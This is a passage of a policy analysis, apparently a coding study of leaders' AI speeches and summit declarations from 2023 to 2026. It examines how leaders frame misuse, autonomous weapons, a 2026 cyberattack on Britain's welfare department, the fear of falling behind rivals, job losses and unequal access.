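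If leaders keep mentioning misuse because it is convenient, they should do so even at summits that promote AI. The Paris summit is a good test because JD Vance began by saying that he had not come to discuss AI safety. He still gave at least five of the 95 sentences in Vance (2025), *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, to "hostile foreign adversaries". In Grabien's transcript of the passage, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accuses them of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. He also accuses some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armies. He promised to block such efforts but did not mention China, as CBS News pointed out. Narendra Modi, the summit's co-chair, also asked for action on cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes in his opening address.

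In the joint texts, by contrast, the Paris signatories wrote only of "information integrity", and the New Delhi signatories did not mention misuse at all. Governments that needed each other's signatures could hardly denounce hostile states, but they could have mentioned terrorists, whom they all oppose. Ministers at Seoul had named non-state actors less than nine months before Paris. The Kananaskis statement is stronger evidence that the need for rivals' consent does not explain the omissions, because the G7 leaders are allies.

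Convenience explains why a leader keeps security risks in a speech, but it does not ensure that a text about prosperity or inclusion will include them. The leaders may have thought their security officials would deal with those risks elsewhere. Britain did object, and gave the Paris text's thin treatment of national security as one reason for refusing to sign it.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots, select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. They fit none of the risk categories well. An army that launches such a weapon intends the harm, so the harm is not an accident, and a weapon that works as designed has not escaped human control. Yet speakers at the UN object that humans have given up control.

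António Guterres told the General Assembly in September 2025 that "No machine should decide who lives or dies", according to the United Nations' *Amid Multiple Crises, Secretary-General Urges Leaders to Choose Cooperation over Chaos*. A day later, Costa Rica's speaker called for a legally binding treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, though Costa Rica has no army and would give up nothing under it.

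President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine said that drones and AI had produced the most destructive arms race in human history. According to the Digital Watch Observatory's highlights, he also compared the urgency of rules for AI in weapons to that of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In the same speech he offered to share Ukraine's war-tested weapons with partners. A country under invasion can reasonably seek international rules while still relying on drones.

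The question also came up at the 2024 G7 summit in Apulia, where Pope Francis, a guest and the Vatican's head of state, called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

None of the five texts from the AI summit series mentions weapons that select their own targets. The Seoul ministers came closest when they included chemical and biological weapons in their definition of severe risk, but only in the hands of non-state groups. Their definition does not cover a government's use of self-targeting drones.

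One reason is that governments discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere. A UN expert group works on them, and world leaders backed its work in the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement they adopted in September 2024. A separate American declaration, which Harris promoted, aims for responsible use and does not ban the weapons. Another reason, which no government has given, is that several countries at the AI summits are developing such weapons and would resist condemning them. Coders should count autonomous weapons separately from misuse, because combining the two would make the UN look much more worried about criminals and terrorists than it is.

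### The attack on Britain's welfare department

On Thursday 26 November 2026 a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state pension and most working-age benefits. Officials took its online services down as a precaution. Two days later the department confirmed that the attack was deliberate, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

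Burnham raised the cyberattack on the British government on the Monday, in the same committee hearing where he warned about self-improving AI. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, he first treated the "speed and nature" of the activity as a sign that the attackers had used AI tools, then said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street used the weaker wording that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" it. McFadden, by then the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attack was malicious and that AI tools had enabled it.

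On 1 December the services were still down, though payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken customer data. The government had not named a suspect or said which agency had judged that AI was involved. Burnham had not explained whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI involvement, since criminals have used fast automated tools for decades. Burnham may have had better evidence, but the public could not check it.

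The Straits Times reported his wider claim that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the subject, had also described a marked rise. Some of any increase could be due to officials looking harder for signs of AI. The centre added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that organisations needed to get the basics right, advice that would also have applied before ChatGPT.

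The remedies were familiar too. The Prime Minister's Office announced an investigation, a review of lessons from the department, and a quick check of every other department's defences. It also promised to pass a bill that would require essential service providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill did not yet cover government services like the one that had just gone offline. Ministers proposed an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

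The attack should be labelled "misuse, framed" because Burnham and McFadden attributed it to a culprit of sorts, judged it and proposed remedies. If investigators find that an AI agent acted without instructions, the label will have to change, and the attack will become the evidence for loss of control that Burnham seemed to want in his speech.

### What the word "security" leaves out

A government that treats AI as a security issue will attend to the work its security officials recognise, and may neglect everything else. The British safety institute is the best evidence for this objection. In 2023 Sunak promised that it would examine all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. When ministers put "security" in its name in 2025, the institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kraus describes as backpedalling.

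Defenders of the word "security" can answer that it helps important work continue. According to Kraus, some American Republicans believe "AI safety" is a polite name for left-wing social policy. Officials who test models for biological or cyber risks have an easier time with such politicians if they call the work security.

The British institute has also kept working on risks other than hacking. Under its new name, it wrote the November 2026 letter that gave Burnham his warning about control. In it, the institute said that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The letter is evidence that the institute still covers loss of control, but not that it covers harms without an attacker, such as that of the pensioner in Harris's London speech who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

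## Falling behind rivals as the danger

Leaders who warn about falling behind rivals usually blame caution, in the form of slow permits, strict laws or nervous officials, whereas those who warn about misuse blame the people who misuse AI. The risk of falling behind appears in none of the summit declarations, so the evidence of how leaders describe it comes from their speeches and from statements by the G7, whose members are allies.

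### Two meanings of "race"

Some people who talk about an AI race think that racing makes AI unsafe, because companies and governments that fear coming second cut their tests short and give AI systems work that their staff cannot check. They want the competitors to slow down together. Others think the danger is losing, because a rival will get the growth, the weapons and the power to set the rules, so they want to speed up.

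An example with invented numbers shows how the fear of losing can produce an unsafe race. Two governments each decide whether to require safety tests. If both do, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1, because accidents cancel much of the benefit. If only one requires tests, it gains 0 and its rival gains 4. Whatever the other does, each government gains more by skipping the tests, so both skip them and gain 1 instead of 3.

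If a government believes accidents are rare, it will think two countries would also gain 3 each without tests, and it will see no reason for a treaty. Much of leaders' disagreement over a treaty is about how much harm those accidents would do.

When leaders talk about an AI race, they nearly always present losing it as the danger. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, called AI "the global race of our lives". In Paris a month later Emmanuel Macron said "We are back in the race now", and Ursula von der Leyen said the race was "far from over". None of them said that racing might make AI less safe. That idea is more common among experts, as in the House of Lords Library's account of passive loss of control. Volodymyr Zelensky came closer to it than most leaders when he warned the UN about a destructive arms race.

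Searching for the word "race" would be an unreliable way to find speeches that present falling behind rivals as a danger. JD Vance, the American vice president, never used the word in his Paris speech, although the speech was largely about winning the AI race. Starmer used it to describe the treatment of a stroke patient, "a race against the clock".

### Starmer and Macron, before Vance spoke

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, credits Vance with a speech that "reset the global dialogue on international AI policy". The dates don't support this, because Starmer made his case a week before the Trump administration took office and Macron made his the evening before Vance spoke.

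Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, began with a prison officer whose doctors used AI to find a blood clot in her brain. "Every second of delay increases the risk of paralysis", he said, and in the rest of the speech he treated delay as a danger to a country too. He said some countries would make AI breakthroughs and export them while others bought them, so Britain had to choose whether to be an "AI maker or AI taker". He accepted all the recommendations of a review by Matt Clifford, who had helped to prepare the Bletchley summit, and promised faster planning permission, quicker grid connections and twenty times as much public computing power.

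Starmer argued that "fears of a small risk" often made people miss a massive opportunity, and that the "far bigger risk" was to be "left behind by those who do" go for it. He was talking about public services, where he had seen new technology make staff fearful and inhibited, though out of context he seems to be dismissing the dangers discussed at Bletchley. Earlier in the speech he praised the previous government for setting up the AI Safety Institute and promised to make the technology safe. He complained that his predecessors had stopped at safety and left the rest to the market. He fully described the danger of falling behind but mentioned AI's own dangers without specifying them.

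Macron spoke at the end of the Paris summit's first day, to an audience that included many investors. The official text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), presents the problem as a gap that France and Europe want to narrow, caused by the fact that "we are most of the time too slow". His remedy was the "Notre-Dame approach", named after the cathedral that France rebuilt quickly after setting a deadline and streamlining procedures. He ended this part of the speech with "Let's rush."

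In his speech to investors, Macron did not present any country as an enemy. He wanted to work with American, Chinese and Indian companies, though he also urged European firms to buy European. He did not turn to "smart regulation" until the next day. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit* reports that he then put trust and international governance alongside rapid acceleration. Stieffatre's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* adds that he wanted to prevent the use of AI for "mass control". Someone who coded only the speech to investors would miss that warning.

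### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen and a half minutes on 11 February. After setting safety aside in his first minute, he complained that conferences on new technology tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and announced four points:

1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
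3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
4. The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path".

Vance argued that regulation burdens smaller firms, which he said face endless legal bills under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and some of which block European users to avoid them. He also said that the people who ask most loudly for regulation often already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether a safety rule would serve the public or "the incumbent". That is a fair question to put to any company that lobbies for rules, but a rule can suit a large company and still be a good one.

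He also threatened foreign governments that he had heard were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, saying that America "cannot and will not accept that". Associated Press (2025) treated the speech as a rebuke to the Europeans and described a "three-way rift" between a hands-off United States, a strict Europe and a China that expands AI through state-backed companies.

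Vance used the word "safety" five times without naming anything an unsafe AI system might do. He said the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he allowed that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters". He used "risk" and its variants three times, to describe leaders who are too risk averse, firms that risk fines, and innovators who need to take risks.

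Few listeners can have doubted that Vance meant China when he recalled cheap security cameras and 5G equipment "exported by authoritarian regimes" and warned that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He was warning that China might get ahead, but also telling the other countries in the room that they would depend on somebody's AI and that it had better be America's.

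He mentioned workers at the start and again near the end. He said AI would "never replace human beings", which coders should record as a denial of labour disruption.

Vance acknowledged dangers besides misuse by hostile governments, including that "massive players" might use AI to control users' thoughts. He also complained about image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black, a present harm for which he gave both a cause and a judgement. But the Bletchley signatories listed "bias mitigation" alongside fairness and privacy, while Vance meant a political slant, so a count of the word "bias" would treat two opposed complaints as one.

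He closed by talking about the sword of Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. Such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands, he said, but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". If governments treated AI as dangerous and held back, he said, they would harm the economy and also change the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. By the end the frame was complete, with a problem (a lost industrial revolution), a cause (overregulation), a judgement ("a terrible mistake") and a remedy (build, and regulate lightly).

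### Von der Leyen and Trump

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given the same day, von der Leyen (2025) called the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety", the label Vance had put aside. She said she too often heard that Europe was late and that the United States and China had got ahead. She disagreed, arguing that the frontier was still moving and that Europe could lead in putting AI to use in industry.

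Von der Leyen defended the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, as one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, and argued that "safety is in the interest of business". She then promised to cut red tape. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concludes that competition had become the EU leaders' major focus. That is right about the emphasis, though von der Leyen still presented safety as a competitive advantage. The larger change is that, seventeen months after reading out the statement on extinction, she named no danger from AI except that its benefits might not reach everyone.

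President Trump described this danger most plainly on 23 July 2025 in Washington, before signing three executive orders. He said that "America is the country that started the AI race" and that it was "going to win it" (White House, *President Trump at AI Summit*). He continued, "we will not allow any foreign nation to beat us" (Spokane Public Radio, *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race*, 2025). The orders called for faster permits and more exports of American AI (GovCIO Media, *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure*).

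Unlike Vance, Trump named China. In the machine-made transcript in Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 5*, he argues that AI developers cannot pay for every article their models learn from, saying that China does not do so. He also says the United States leads China "very substantially" and that he gets on well with President Xi. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told reporters that winning was "non-negotiable", according to Fox News' *Trump's highly anticipated AI plan details revealed*.

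| Speaker | Rival | What slows the country down | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer, 13 January 2025 | Countries that "go for it", unnamed | Fear of new technology in public services; slow planning and grid connections | Computing power, planning reform, data access |
| Macron, 10 February 2025 | None as an enemy; a gap to close | Slow procedures | The "Notre-Dame approach" |
| Von der Leyen, 11 February 2025 | The United States and China | Red tape; too little access to computing power | Wider use in industry, public supercomputers |
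| Vance, 11 February 2025 | "Authoritarian regimes" | Overregulation; unreliable power | Light rules, American chips and power plants |
| Trump, 23 July 2025 | China and "any foreign nation" | State laws, copyright payments, red tape | One federal standard, faster building |

### The G7 from Hiroshima to Evian

The G7 is the best place to look for a change in what allies are willing to say jointly. In the Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023, its leaders asked AI developers to test their models for dangers including biological weapons and models that copy themselves or train other models, which is close to what leaders now call recursive self-improvement.

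Twenty months later, at Kananaskis, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" that does not contain the word "safety" or mention the biological threats in the code. The leaders were still interested in technology, and digital subjects made up a record 47% of all their commitments at the summit, by the count of the G7 Research Group (2026). An essay in *G7 France*, a collection on the G7, describes the aims of the summit's technology work as growth, resilience and competitiveness, with some attention to inclusion and security.

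The same contributor expected the next summit, at Evian in June 2026, to focus on AI safety, but it did so only in part. Risk returned to a G7 text in the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), where the leaders cite the "rapid advancement" of frontier models' capabilities and hand the issue to their finance ministers and central bank governors. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that officials, with regulators and cybersecurity experts, would assess the effects on financial stability, productivity and labour markets.

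At Evian the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) calls access a key topic of the summit. Starmer had worried that falling behind would mean Britain had to buy other people's AI. By Evian, America's allies also had to ask whether Americans would let them have the best models at all.

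### The argument and its weak points

The speeches share an argument, which no speaker laid out in full, that caution is itself a risk because AI's benefits are large, rules slow its development and use, and delay weakens a country's growth and security.

Few people dispute that AI's benefits are large, but the leaders' examples don't show that caution about frontier models would mean losing them. Starmer cited stroke scans, lesson plans, potholes and missed hospital appointments. Doctors were already using AI for strokes under existing law, and nobody at Bletchley had proposed to stop them. The dangers discussed there came from frontier models. Those models will probably bring larger benefits than the older tools did, but that is a forecast, as are the warnings.

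The claim that rules make countries fall behind mixes up AI safety rules with other kinds of rule. Starmer wanted faster planning permission, Macron wanted faster authorisation for data centres, and Vance's examples were privacy and online content. None of them named an AI safety test that had delayed a useful product, though Macron did mention clinical trials, which are a safety test for medicines. The best defence of the claim is that AI safety rules were only just being introduced. DFRLab notes that the EU required lengthy risk assessments and audits of advanced models before release, and these cost money even when they find no problems.

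Von der Leyen argued that a rule can speed things up if it replaces many others. Trump made the same point when he asked for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states". Both accept that companies need some rules, so their disagreement is over how strict the single standard should be.

How much delay harms a country depends on whether it is late to invent AI or late to use it. Von der Leyen draws this distinction, and a country can be late to invent AI but early to use it. Other countries caught up with Britain even though it was, in Starmer's words, the "first industrial nation". But AI may be different if it speeds up its own development, because a small lead could then grow instead of shrinking. The talks at Evian also suggest that late users may depend on the goodwill of whoever got there first.

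For the United States, the security part of the argument conflicts with Trump's boast that the country leads "very substantially," because a country that far ahead could spend a few months on testing and keep its lead. His supporters would answer that leads shrink, and Vance said that some regimes had already stolen AI. But companies that rush are building better models for thieves to take, and protecting those models better would also slow the companies down.

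The conclusion is true as far as it goes. Delay has costs, and someone who might have lived with better medicine pays them. But a cost on one side settles nothing until someone weighs it against the other:

caution is worth it if (chance of harm × size of harm × share that caution prevents) > cost of delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a round of testing costs £10 billion in lost growth and halves a 1% chance of a £2 trillion disaster. It prevents an expected loss of £10 billion, so it breaks even. A leader who thinks the chance is 2% should want the tests, and one who thinks it is 0.5% should not. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak argued that even an unlikely loss of control justified preparation. Starmer reasoned in the same way but treated the lost growth as the larger loss, though neither gave figures.

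The formula also doesn't account for whether a loss is permanent. A country can recover lost growth later, but people might never regain control of an AI system that escaped it. Vance's closing story is a kind of answer to this, since he thought a free society that fell behind could also suffer a permanent loss.

### Autumn 2026

Warnings about loss of control returned in September 2026, but Trump still invoked competition at the UN and again in November, when he said he would accept guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. In Paris, the fear of falling behind had been a reason to avoid strict rules, but by November it only limited the rules Trump was willing to consider. An early hint of this change came in June, when the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described an order that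 paired global leadership in AI with the defence of government computer systems.

The leaders who signed the Call for Control did not directly answer the argument that falling behind rivals is the danger, and they did not include competition among their reasons for concern. A campaigner, Anthony Aguirre, did mention a "superintelligence race" in the title of his response. A leader who does not discuss the race has no reply when a colleague asks what happens if China does not slow down.

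Andy Burnham's proposed compact among the G20 countries comes closer to answering the fear of falling behind, because the United States and China are both members. In the example of the two governments, an agreement gets each of them 3 instead of 1, if each can check that the other is really testing. But Burnham's subject is AI that builds better AI, where the fear of losing is hardest to set aside, because a country whose AI improved itself might pull away from its rivals for good. A government afraid of losing will therefore be least willing to stop the work that most worries people who fear losing control of AI.

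## Labour disruption

At the Paris summit, JD Vance promised that AI would never replace human beings. Narendra Modi, the summit's co-chair, told the same audience that "Loss of jobs is AI's most feared disruption", but he mentioned the fear in order to calm it, as most leaders do when they talk about jobs.

### Lost jobs, worse jobs and who gets the gains

AI's "impact on work" can mean several things. *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023), a commentary from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, gives examples of two. A voice artist lost most of their work to AI models trained, without the artist's knowledge, on recordings from casting sessions. Postal workers kept their jobs but had to make more deliveries per shift for the same pay.

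Other workers can keep their jobs only by learning new skills, because their old ones have lost value. Sometimes a company produces more with the same staff and gives the extra money to its owners. Training may help someone whose skills are out of date, but it doesn't help a postal worker whose problem is the number of deliveries.

Coders should record which kind of harm a speaker describes. A call for training is not enough for the labour disruption label, since a government may want training simply to raise productivity. A complaint about owners' profits counts as labour disruption if the speaker says that workers' pay or conditions suffer. Otherwise it is closer to unequal access.

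### Sunak's "co-pilot"

In his Royal Society speech in October 2023, Sunak left jobs out of his list of dangers and mentioned them only as something AI would create. He praised AI for cutting the time needed to prepare papers for benefits tribunals from a week to less than an hour, but did not discuss what staff would do with the time saved.

Journalists asked Sunak about jobs straight afterwards. According to LBC's *Sunak* (2023), he said that AI "doesn't just automate and take people's jobs" and that people should think of it as a "co-pilot". He admitted that there would be changes in the labour market, argued that technology makes economies more prosperous over time, and called a world-class education system the best protection.

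The same thing happened at Bletchley a week later. Sunak did not mention jobs in his closing statement, but *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'* (Heren, 2023) reports that at the press conference he said "I know this is an anxiety that people have" and again described AI as a co-pilot. That evening he told Elon Musk that the idea of AI taking jobs was "still a concern". The Independent reports that Musk predicted a time would come "when no job is needed", and Sunak replied that he believed work gives people meaning.

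IFOW objected that "co-pilot" describes AI tools for well-paid people who already control their own work, while many other workers must follow the software's instructions. It also noted that work was not on the summit's formal agenda, although Kamala Harris had emphasised it in her London speech.

In his answers, Sunak acknowledged the fear, appealed to the history of technology for reassurance, and offered education or training, a pattern later leaders also used.

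### The G7's plan for work

Italy put AI and employment on the G7's agenda in 2024. Gulf Today's *G7 agrees to launch action plan over AI impact on labour* (2024) reports that the discussions covered AI's possible benefits and the risk of it "depriving people of work". The leaders were vaguer in their June communiqué from Apulia. In the Prime Minister of Canada's copy, they promise "quality jobs, and decent work" and ask their labour ministers for an action plan, which should also address "potential challenges and risks to our labor markets".

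The ministers were far more specific when they met in Cagliari in September, as their colleagues had been in Seoul. The G7 Labour and Employment Ministers' *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024) warns of more intense work, mental distress, digital surveillance, weaker bargaining power and unfair pay. The ministers were cautious about job losses, citing "limited evidence of a net negative impact on aggregate employment levels so far". For workers AI did displace, they suggested retraining and adequate social protection, but only as "actions to consider".

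L7 and B7, the union and employer groups that advise the G7, welcomed the plan. In a joint statement, they also asked for productivity gains to be redistributed fairly among workers, which the leaders had not promised.

A year later, at Kananaskis, the leaders wrote of "preparing workers for AI-driven transitions" and ordered a voluntary collection of good practices. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the only threat to jobs they identified was to "job security" in the cultural and creative sectors. The collection, the Government of Canada's *Compendium of best practices*, kept more of the ministers' detail. Its chapters include fairness in the workplace, privacy, and workers' health and dignity. The leaders had passed the subject of bad jobs to officials, so their own texts give the mistaken impression that the G7 had nearly lost interest in it.

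### Modi's passage, coded in full

PMIndia, the Indian prime minister's official website, has the full text of Modi's Paris speech. The passage on jobs is about 45 words long.

| Part of the frame | Modi's words | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "Loss of jobs is AI's most feared disruption" | Present, but as a fear that people have |
| Cause | "AI's" | Barely present; he does not explain how AI would remove jobs |
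| Judgement | "work does not disappear due to technology" | Present and reassuring |
| Remedy | "invest in skilling and re-skilling our people" | Present, without a cost, a date or anyone responsible |

Modi's remarks get the label "labour disruption, framed" because he names the risk and proposes a remedy. Coders should also add "denied" because he rejects the idea that work will disappear for good. His largest omission is employers, who decide whether to replace workers with AI. He also doesn't identify the workers most at risk or explain what they would live on while they retrained.

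Modi's appeal to history is about the total amount of work, which can grow while many people are worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI removes 100,000 clerical jobs in a year and creates 120,000 technical ones, and that a quarter of the clerks can move into the new jobs within that year. The country has gained 20,000 jobs, but 75,000 clerks are out of work. This would count as labour disruption even if Modi is right about history, because the definition depends on how quickly workers can adjust.

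History may also be a poor guide this time. The G7 labour ministers wrote that AI differs from earlier automation because it extends to non-routine cognitive tasks, the kind of work that displaced clerks used to move up into. Leaders can rightly answer that people have before underestimated how many jobs the economy can create, but that is a reason for hope and doesn't show that the new jobs will arrive in time.

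The remedy, teaching new skills, has a similar problem. Sunak said it was hard to predict how everyone's job would change, and Modi later said it was difficult to predict what kinds of jobs would emerge. If so, governments cannot know which skills to teach. General education partly avoids this problem, as does income support, which works whatever the new jobs turn out to be.

### From Paris to New Delhi

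At his own summit in February 2026, Modi spoke about work for roughly 140 words, three times as long as in Paris. In PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he recalls that nobody had imagined how many jobs the internet would create and calls the future of work "a new opportunity". He again appeals to history and calls for training, and now wants skilling to become "a mass movement", but he no longer mentions the fear of job losses that these points were meant to answer. Near the end he says that India sees "fortune in AI" and not fear.

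Modi was similarly upbeat elsewhere during the summit. narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi takes part in Leaders' Plenary Session* (2026) quotes him saying that humanity "has always turned disruptions into opportunities". In an article that the Embassy of India in Sweden published, he predicted, "Entirely new professions will emerge". When an interviewer raised the fear of job losses, he again pointed to history and skills, according to Lokmat Times' *With right skills, preparation, our youth will lead future of work* (2026).

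Emmanuel Macron also presented jobs as a benefit of AI in New Delhi. B360 Nepal's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to shape rules with allies* reports his claim that French AI start-ups were creating "dozens of thousands" of jobs.

### Wong and Trump in 2026

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, moved in the opposite direction from Modi. In February 2026 he told parliament that the country would not have "jobless growth", according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore will avoid jobless growth amid AI push, says Lawrence Wong* (2026). On 1 May he told a trade union rally that he could not promise there would be no disruption. "Jobs will change. Some will disappear," he said, and he expected the change to be faster than any before it (Wong, 2026, *PM Lawrence Wong at May Day Rally 2026*).

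Wong explained the cause better than Modi had, describing how one person with AI agents could do work that used to need an entire team. He compared this to the spread of spreadsheets in the 1990s, when offices needed fewer data entry clerks but more accountants and analysts. He then weakened the comparison by saying that AI was far more powerful and would have a much greater impact.

Besides training, Wong's remedies included a new agency to combine training with job matching, a support scheme for job seekers, and committees in which unions and employers plan changes together. He also addressed who gets the gains, citing the rail company SMRT, which had raised productivity at a depot with automation and AI and was paying every employee a special bonus of $1,600. His account includes all four parts of the frame, though he did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or which ones.

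He promised to protect every worker but not every job, and repeated the idea through the year. At the National Day Rally in August, he said the government would not leave affected workers "to fend for themselves" (HCAMag, *Singapore pledges support to workers hit by AI disruption*). In October he stressed unions, fair rules for redundancies and sharing the gains widely (Devaraj, 2026, *S’pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely*).

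Four days later he raised a more specific worry, that AI might break the "bottom rung" of the career ladder. CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026) quotes his warning to employers "not to automate away the learning" that junior staff get from routine work. *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) adds that he wanted employers to keep mentoring young employees.

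Donald Trump spoke only of the jobs AI would create. In Tech Times UK's *Trump Says AI Will Create 'Millions and Millions' of Jobs* (2026), he uses them to defend building data centres, which many local residents oppose. Darren Jones, the former British cabinet minister, was far gloomier that month. In International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026), he worries that AI will destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, which would cut tax revenue and raise welfare costs. The government would then have less money for retraining just as more people needed it.

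| Leader and occasion | Loss | Appeal to history | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, Royal Society speech, October 2023 | Not named | None about job losses | None for job losses |
| Sunak, Bletchley press conference, November 2023 | An "anxiety" | Productivity helps the economy over time | Education and skills |
| Modi, Paris, February 2025 | "Most feared disruption" | Work changes but does not disappear | Training |
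| Modi, New Delhi, February 2026 | Not named | The internet created jobs | Training as a "mass movement" |
| Wong, May Day rally, May 2026 | "Some will disappear" | Spreadsheets, with a warning that AI is stronger | Training, job matching, support for jobseekers |

### Dropped, or turned into a promise?

Labour disruption dropped out between Modi's two summit speeches. In the second, he promises new jobs but mentions no job losses, so the speech does not get the label under the codebook. The declarations changed in the same way between the two summits.

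But leaders kept talking about jobs, which is the best evidence that they turned the risk into a promise. If they had forgotten the risk, they would have stopped mentioning jobs, as the joint texts stopped mentioning biological weapons. Modi spent more time on work in New Delhi than in Paris. The fear also came back quickly when a journalist at Bletchley or an interviewer in India raised it.

The second reading fits the summit speeches better. Wong is an exception to both readings, and his audience may partly explain why. Union members at a May Day rally want to know what happens if they lose their jobs, while a host inviting investors to build AI in his country has little reason to dwell on job losses. Wong's October warning about junior staff is harder to explain this way, since he gave it at a bank's conference.

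### What happened to American jobs

American figures for 2026 support some of the optimism. *One Million Jobs, Zero Apocalypse* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI had created about a million American jobs, while companies had attributed about 200,000 layoffs to it. The million seems to be the sum of about 320,000 jobs above trend in industries related to data centres and about 730,000 above trend in professions such as software development.

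That comparison makes AI's effect on jobs look too favourable. "Above trend" means more jobs than past growth would have predicted, and AI may not have caused all of them. The layoffs include only those that a company publicly blamed on AI. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may not disclose its role. The layoff count also excludes openings that disappear when a company stops hiring graduates.

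Even so, the known losses are small. The 200,000 layoffs equal about 12% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers laid off or discharged in an average month of 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hallas (2026) reports in *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* that experts find the job market far better than forecasters had expected, even in industries they had thought vulnerable.

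Bolt also cites an unemployment rate of 4.1% and argues that young workers are doing far better than the pessimists expected. A low overall rate doesn't settle Wong's worry about entry-level jobs, because it can stay low while people with jobs keep them and newcomers struggle to find work. A rise in unemployment wouldn't clearly point to AI either. Wong spent much of his May Day speech on the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and its effect on energy prices, and an oil shock can stop companies from hiring even without AI.

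So far the totals are consistent with Modi's claim that work does not disappear, while Trump's "millions and millions" exceeds even the favourable estimate Bolt relays. Neither Modi nor Trump addressed the mismatch between the jobs lost and gained. The data centre boom creates work for electricians, plumbers and construction crews, while Wong saw AI agents taking over office tasks such as drafting reports and handling administration, and a laid-off administrator cannot become an electrician in a month. The gains also depend on where companies build the data centres, so a country that imports its AI could lose the office jobs without getting the construction work.

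## Unequal access and harms already happening

Besides complaining about lost office jobs, leaders of countries that import their AI say that a few rich countries and companies own the technology and decide how it works. Critics who think summits have spent too long on AI escaping human control often group this complaint with the harm AI already does, such as wrongful arrests and fake pornography, but the two problems need different remedies.

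Unequal access and present harms need different responses. A hospital with no software to read X-rays needs AI, but a hospital whose software misses tumours in patients unlike those whose scans trained it needs better AI, or none. A government that answers both problems with "more AI" will help the first hospital and may make things worse at the second.

Concentrated power is a borderline case. If a speaker complains that a few companies own AI and everyone else has no share in it or influence over it, the label is unequal access. If the complaint is about what those companies do to people, such as taking their data, the label is present harm. When a speaker makes both complaints, as many do, coders should use both labels.

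### Harris and the word "existential"

In her London speech on the day Bletchley opened, Kamala Harris discussed threats "currently causing harm" alongside those usually called existential. Besides the pensioner and the woman threatened with deepfakes, she described a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition and a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction. She wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

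The father's case resembles a real one. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

Harris also gave a cause, saying that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies "choose to prioritize profit over the wellbeing of their customers". Her remedies included new laws, a national programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals, and tools to help people recognise AI-generated content. Ten philanthropic foundations had committed $200 million to work such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Coders should therefore label present harms as "framed", with all four parts.

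Harris's use of "existential" leaves out permanence, which is largely why people worry about extinction. A pensioner can get his health plan back, and a court can release an innocent man, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Her case is stronger without the word, because the harms she listed were already happening in 2023, and a government can act on them without settling its view of extinction, which was a forecast. She asked for a wider agenda on the opening day of a summit whose hosts had deliberately chosen a narrow one, but she did not ask anyone to ignore cyberattacks or biological weapons.

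### Two meanings of "bias"

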